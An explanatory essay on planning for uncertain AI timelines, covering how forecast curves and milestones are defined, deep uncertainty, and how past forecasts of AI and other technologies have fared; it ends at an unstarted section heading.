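# Planning for AI capabilities when nobody knows when they will arrive

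## What a timeline forecast says and what makes uncertainty deep

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to do things it cannot yet do, such as run a research project or do a whole job without supervision. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites publish them, often as a single year. Governments and businesses read them because the results of decisions like hiring staff or signing a long contract can depend on how soon AI can do the work. They have to make these decisions even though nobody knows when that will be.

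A hypothetical public agency has 600 caseworkers who read benefit applications, chase missing documents and decide who qualifies. This year it has to choose whether to sign a five-year contract for case-management software and how many trainees to hire. The right choices depend partly on when AI will be able to handle an ordinary case as well as an experienced caseworker. If that happens within two years, the agency will spend the rest of the contract paying for software designed around manual work. If it takes fifteen years and the agency has stopped hiring, there will be a backlog and too few experienced people to clear it.

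### What exactly is supposed to arrive

A *milestone* is a stated level of AI capability whose arrival somebody is forecasting, such as handling an ordinary case as well as an experienced caseworker. A *timeline forecast* is a prediction of when AI will reach a milestone, given either as one date or as probabilities spread over many dates.

Most public argument is about a much bigger milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people often mean different things by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions. One defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever tasks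 the AI can do. In wargaming exercises in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with the definition they used and the lead time they thought they had.

Defining a milestone precisely helps, but it can also make the milestone uninteresting. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with the site's forecasters that AI would very probably meet that standard before 2040. They thought this meant little for policy, because exam performance does not even show whether AI will replace workers. A milestone about the agency's own cases would be more useful to it than one about exams.

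Vague milestones such as AGI have some use at a distance, but they become less useful as they get closer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly pack ropes for the poor visibility, even though they won't be able to say exactly which step took them into the cloud.

### One curve, three answers

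A timeline forecast can be drawn as a curve over the coming years. Its height at a given year shows how likely the milestone is to arrive in that year, and the area under it up to any date is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. For AI, these curves usually rise steeply to a peak a few years out and then fall slowly into a long tail, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades.

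Ord's example is a forecast curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve's shape matters more here than its numbers, because they date from early 2026 and Kokotajlo's group has since revised its forecasts.

| Answer to "when?" | On this curve | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year (the mode) | 2028 | The peak of the curve |
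| Median year | 2030 | An even chance of arrival by then |
| 10% to 90% range | 2027 to some time after 2050 | A 1 in 10 chance of arrival before the range, and 1 in 10 after it |

The most likely year misleads people. On Kokotajlo's numbers, 2028 is more likely than any other single year, but there is only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by then. So someone can name 2028 as the most likely year and still expect the milestone to arrive later. The median falls well after the mode because much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years.

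Confusing these answers can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's group complained, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new figure based on medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group had moved its dates somewhat later, but the comparison could not show by how much. On the curve above, the same mistake would produce an apparent two-year delay even if nobody had changed their forecast.

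The median is a better single number, but only somewhat. Forethought's essay points out that most people hear "four years" as roughly "between three and five", when the forecaster means that arrival is possible next year or in the second half of the century. For planning, it helps to divide the forecast into periods. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely period would have left out 65% of the probability.

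### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecaster with a clear milestone and a clear curve may still be answering a different question from the planner's. Sarma and colleagues separate three events. *Capability* exists when an AI system can first do the task, most likely inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when organisations have built that ability into products and everyday work. *Transformation* begins when the effects show up at scale, for instance in productivity or the labour market.

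Suppose the agency asks an adviser when AI will do casework. The adviser might answer 2027, because by then some model will handle an ordinary case correctly in a test. The answer might also be 2031, when the agency will have bought a product, got it past the lawyers and connected it to its records, or 2038, when casework will have stopped being a common job. (All three dates are invented.) All three answers could be right, because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the transformation, so they may disagree much less than their dates suggest.

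The evidence also differs from stage to stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path somewhat differently, into invention, innovation and diffusion. For example, a language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people making simple apps with the editor are early adopters. He stresses the big gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

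One common measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, the organisation behind the measure, corrects two misreadings of it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, because the test tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. Casework is less tidy than these tasks because letters go missing and applicants may be distressed.

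It is unclear how long the gaps between the stages will last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so planners should not count on a long delay.

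Which date matters depends on the decision. For the agency's software contract, it is the date of deployment, because a model that works only in a laboratory can't process the agency's claims. For its fraud defences, it is the date when applicants get a tool that forges convincing supporting documents, whether or not the agency has deployed any AI itself.

### When uncertainty is deep

The problems so far have been about meaning, and careful definitions can clear up many of them, but not all. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

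There is a name for this condition. Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term *deep uncertainty* when at least one of these questions has no answer that analysts know, or none that everyone involved in the decision accepts:

- which model describes how the parts of the system affect each other
- what probabilities to put on the important unknowns in the model
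- how to value the possible outcomes

They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but the idea is older. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot.

The agency has all three problems. Its advisers disagree about the model, specifically whether more computing power will keep producing more capable AI. They also put different odds on 2030. The director, who wants shorter waiting times, may weigh a lost job differently than the caseworkers' union does, so the two could accept the same forecast and still want different plans.

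*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) places deep uncertainty on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance, with four levels in between.

At **Level 1**, the future is clear enough that the past is a good guide to it. For example, rubbish collection might be late, but nobody makes a contingency plan. An analyst at most varies the inputs slightly to see whether the answer changes.

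Choosing a supermarket queue is a **Level 2** problem. The shopper cannot know which queue will move fastest, but has seen enough queues to estimate the probabilities. The sensible choice is the one with the best expected result at an acceptable risk.

At **Level 3**, planners consider a few possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. A driver can keep an umbrella in the car without working out the chance of rain, because the umbrella makes each possible outcome tolerable. Similarly, planners write a handful of scenarios and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. The weakness of this approach is that the real future may not be among the scenarios.

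**Level 4** is deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues give two examples from personal life, choosing whom to marry and choosing a profession. Both choices have many possible outcomes and consequences that last for decades, and a person's idea of a good outcome may change along the way. Marchau and colleagues divide the level into 4a, where people can still sketch many plausible futures, and 4b, where people know only that they do not know what could happen.

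### Where AI timing belongs, and who would disagree

The timing of AI capabilities looks like a Level 4a problem. A planner can list plausible futures, from arrival next year to arrival after 2050, but experts don't agree on the odds or on a model for predicting the date from research and computing power. Parts of the problem are less uncertain. Sarma and colleagues say that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value, and predicting whether next year's models will be somewhat better at paperwork than this year's is probably closer to a Level 2 problem.

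Many forecasters would resist the label "deep uncertainty", with some reason. Once Kokotajlo has put a probability on every year, the problem has the form of Level 2, and a planner can weigh each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best expected result. This is the Bayesian approach to decisions, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief and so does not need a long run of past cases. Planners can use it even when forecasters disagree. Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that it would be reasonable to blend the curves of three forecasters with very different medians into one. Marchau and colleagues report that some experts make a similar argument about climate change, that refusing to give probabilities just leaves non-experts free to make up worse ones.

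How much to trust such a curve depends partly on the forecasters' track record. The usual test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* explains that about 20% of the outcomes that forecasters rate at a probability of 0.20 should occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so a single arrival date can't confirm or refute a curve.

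Some people, called *superforecasters*, do have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The term comes from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, where it meant the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each year (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such skill carries over to events unlike any in the record. They argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that being excellent at forecasting elections doesn't make someone more credible about whether aliens will land. They are criticizing estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, for which they find neither comparable past events nor a tested theory. They are more open to forecasts of AI milestones, since they think someone who has correctly predicted when AI would reach several of them has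 given evidence of skill at predicting the next. So they might well place a narrow, checkable milestone lower on the scale than AGI.

The label survives these objections, I'd say, if one asks whose uncertainty it describes.

Ord calls AI timelines deeply uncertain and publishes his own curve in the same essay. The two are consistent because Lempert and colleagues wrote their definition of deep uncertainty to cover cases where a forecaster has definite probabilities but the people who must decide together do not share them. The agency's director, its finance office and the union could each choose a different published curve and defend it in good faith. To use Level 2 methods, they would first have to agree on one. A public body would then have to justify that choice to the people who bear the consequences, a duty that Narayanan and Kapoor say applies to any official who acts on a forecaster's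 probabilities. Planning methods for deep uncertainty avoid this choice by looking for decisions that work acceptably under several of the curves.

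## How dated AI forecasts have turned out

People have been predicting when AI will reach particular milestones since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The founders of the field mostly expected AI to advance faster than it did. Since about 2021, forecasters have usually made the opposite mistake, and AI has often reached milestones years before most of them expected.

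### Predictions that came too soon

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing better machines in about 1978, with explosive effects on science. By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

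Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original texts and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures.

Later accounts exaggerate some famous bad forecasts. People often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, he expected humans to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with people face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

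Many computer scientists of the time were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and the United States, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 50. The largest group, 42%, correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They concluded that experts contradict each other considerably, and that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the analysis put the comparison with non-experts in doubt. The disagreement among experts is harder to dismiss, because predictions that differ by a century can't all be close to the truth.

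The people who make public predictions are also unrepresentative. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and people who expect it early are more likely to announce a date. AI Impacts guesses that drawing on optimistic groups moves the median date about two decades earlier. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

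### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys avoid some of this problem because they also reach people who would not have volunteered a date. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it.

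Levermore (2023) graded the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by then, and it had managed ten. The total was close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing text and code, and behind them in games and robotics. Researchers had given AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and it took less than seven. They had also given it an even chance of winning at the video game Angry Birds within four years and of folding laundry as well as a person within five and a half, but it had done neither.

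Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had no general lean towards early or late dates. Their score was still modest. Someone who knew that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have scored about the same by giving each task a 31% chance, although nobody knew that total in 2016.

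Forecasts of much larger milestones from the same kind of survey look less solid. In 2016 the median date for human-level AI was 2056. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and they gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A smaller survey a year earlier had put that date 13 years later, at 2060.

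The researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave 2116 as the date when AI would be able to fully automate every occupation. That is 69 years later than their date for machines beating people at every task, even though such machines could presumably do every occupation. The gap suggests that many respondents had not thought through at least one of their answers. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can check them yet, but a planner should not rely on any one of them.

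### The Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On AI, participants had given low probabilities to what then happened.

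| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. A single low forecast would mean little, since unlikely things do happen, but a low average across four results is stronger evidence of a mistake. The four misses are better seen as one large underestimate of how fast language models would improve, because a general improvement in the models raises all four scores.

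Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress a year earlier. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), their predictions were too low, both then and in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts were even further off than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contests, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts in the tournament, so the evidence does not favour either group for AI questions.

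Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend line either. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple methods. For AI, though, assuming no change would have missed every result in the table. Participants did overestimate progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

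### The panel's forecasts since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has since started. The institute asks computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. The panel is new, but outcomes have already exceeded several of its forecasts.

In November and December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. Earlier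 models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Ability therefore rose less than the score did, but the score still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

The same thing happened with METR's time horizon. At the start of a survey in April and May 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

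Forecasts about the use of AI were low as well. Todd (2026) collected 18 months of predictions, including his own from the panel, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

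### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest recent miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI used AI to settle the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The answer is that the equations can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Todd says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

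Other forecasters were closer but still far off. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) put it at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

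Neither a median of 2054 nor a 20% chance by 2030 rules out 2026. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for a similar event, but their question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd wrote in October that formal validation of the Navier-Stokes result could take several years, so that question may stay open for a while. Even so, differences in definition can't account for most of the 28-year error in the 2054 median. In the 2016 survey, researchers had given AI a 10% chance of generating and proving top theorems within ten years and an even chance within fifty, which put the right decade at the early edge of their range.

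### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027. It is full of numbers that people can check. The authors have also revised their own forecasts in public several times, and those revisions are easy to misread because they concern three different milestones:

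- **Automated Coder**: a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human ones with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the authors usually mean by AGI.

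The longest record is for AGI in this last sense. The AI Futures Project has listed the two men's median forecasts up to January 2026, some of them reconstructed from old remarks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved both medians to dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
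| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's date moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, partly because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. He and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later during 2025, when events seemed to be running slower than the scenario. In spring 2026 they moved them earlier again. METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That second change was a judgement that moved his date without any new measurement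 of the trend.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that their ranges differ more than their medians. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, and Lifland's was October 2070. In August, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were vague about this, so not every difference between the earlier and later forecasts reflects a change of mind about technology.

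The biggest surprise came three months later, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

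Kokotajlo and his coauthors changed their forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The evidence behind this change is an estimate that could be some way off. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end of that range, the August model would have looked much better.

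The AI 2027 scenario has done fairly well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated early in the year that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% in August, but it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so progress may not have sped up by that much. A longer version of the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also lists misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, the leading companies' security was weaker than predicted, and fewer Americans than expected named AI as an important problem. The scenario also underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

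### Company leaders

In Todd's scoring from October 2026, leaders of AI companies mostly predicted advances too early, but only by a little. Many people discount these leaders' forecasts because they have an obvious interest in making their technology sound imminent, but in Todd's view, a listener who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts and his own as better than most but too slow.

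AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. By September 2026, the website had judged five prominent predictions and found four of them wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

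The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The website marks a prediction as missed if its deadline passes, even if the event follows soon afterwards, while Todd gives credit for being nearly on time. The website also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five are too few to support a percentage. But not all of them pass even by Todd's rule of thumb. Nearly a year after Musk's deadline, the AI Futures Project, which is not a sceptical group, still treated AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything as a future development. Leaders seem to have been more reliable about the next step in their own products than about AI surpassing people altogether.

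### How poor is the record?

Forecasters often get the direction right and the date wrong. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report says the misses were about timing more than direction. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. The prediction was marked as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

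Forecasts can also get the direction of change wrong. The report also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, which it didn't. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name about AGI by 2027, found three of eight major predictions on track and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade.

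A forecast that gets the direction of AI progress right but the date wrong is little help for a decision that depends on the date. If the benefits agency stops hiring trainees years too early, it will run short of caseworkers, even if AI eventually learns to handle ordinary cases.

Short-range forecasts have a respectable record on some questions. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 for its community's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, which is clearly better than chance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people who predicted results a year ahead. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact on a test of machine learning research, but they were too high on a test of software repairs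 (88% forecast, 81% actual) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

Those 421 people were unusually optimistic about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That may help to explain why they forecast benchmark results more accurately than the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half, predicting that three leading companies would bring in $16 billion a year, when the actual figure reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.

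The errors also differ between the stages of capability, deployment and transformation. Recent forecasts of capability have mostly been too low, as have forecasts of deployment, measured by revenue and use at work. Cautious forecasts of transformation have been right so far. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

A forecaster's accuracy on next year's AI benchmarks is weak evidence of whether they are right about AGI over the next twenty years. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected such machines later. The Persuasion Tournament likewise found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks over the rest of the century.

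Forecasters disagree as much as ever about when AGI will arrive. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Half a year later the *AI 2027* team thought something similar might well arrive before 2028. The Persuasion Tournament's next questions come due in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

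## How timing forecasts for other technologies have turned out

Researchers have checked several large sets of forecasts about when other technologies would arrive. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the studies defined success.

### Large samples of dated forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts for the US Defense Department. They allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 counted as correct if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003. Of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead, 38% to 39% were correct, compared with only 14% of longer ones.

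A forecast's time horizon and method were the only two of nine features that made a statistically significant difference to its accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, so experts were better at predicting whether something would arrive than when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a planner can't correct them by adding a few years to every date.

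The same research firm later applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found enough evidence to check 435 of them, from 16 reports on subjects ranging from world population to spaceflight. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 37% succeeded. Across all subjects, the success rate was about the same at ten years (34%) as beyond twenty (36%). But the rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one, so a steady success rate still means that errors, measured in years, grew with the length of the forecast.

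Mullins also found that forecasts made by extending numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts made by asking experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the low figure may reflect that study more than experts in general.

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned this follow-up, and its researcher Luke Muehlhauser was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) says that old forecasts are often too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, one forecaster predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and most had no reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. Readers usually can't tell how hard the questions were either, so a forecaster who picked easy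 ones may look more skilled than they were.

The most encouraging result concerns military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

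That is much better than 14%, but the test was much easier. A prediction earned full marks if, by 2020, any advanced country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. A weapon that appeared in 1999 counted as a success for 2020, whereas under the 30% rule it would have been a miss. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, left out statements too vague to grade, and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their score measures whether forecasters could name things that would exist within a generation. It is weak evidence of whether they could predict when those things would appear, and it does not measure whether armies adopted them.

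The study's comparison between kinds of technology is more useful, because the same rule applied to all of them. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found the same pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct. Albright's explanation was that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

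AI depends on that same trend, but the trend shows only how much computing power a dollar will buy in five years, not what an AI system will be able to do with it.

### Forecasting a cost with error bars

Cost forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of arrival dates because a technology's cost can be checked every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they predicted costs up to 20 years ahead using only the latest six years of data available at the time, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

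Their model assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage, with random shocks along the way. It works with logarithms, which turn a steady percentage fall into a straight line:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + trend + shock

In the model, the cost does not tend to return to its earlier path after a shock. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Errors therefore build up as shocks accumulate, and any mistake in estimating the trend repeats every year. If the trend is estimated from *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. With five past changes, that expression equals 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast. The typical error is proportional to its square root, so it is five times as large at ten years as at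 one.

Real errors grew in about this way as forecasts extended further ahead. Squared errors were roughly double what the simple formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the spread of errors matched their predictions well. They could say how wrong a forecast was likely to be, which hardly any of the forecasters in the other studies had tried to do.

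The method has limits that matter for AI. The costs that fell fastest were also the least predictable, and AI is changing very fast. The sample also leaves out technologies that failed to improve, so the error bars apply only to a technology the forecaster already has good reason to think is improving. One omitted technology is American nuclear power, which became more expensive. For several decades, experts underestimated its costs by a factor of about three.

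A popular, more elaborate model assumes that costs fall with experience, measured by the total number of units ever made, instead of with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that this model forecast only slightly better than the simple time trend, and that the two usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

### Flight and the chain reaction

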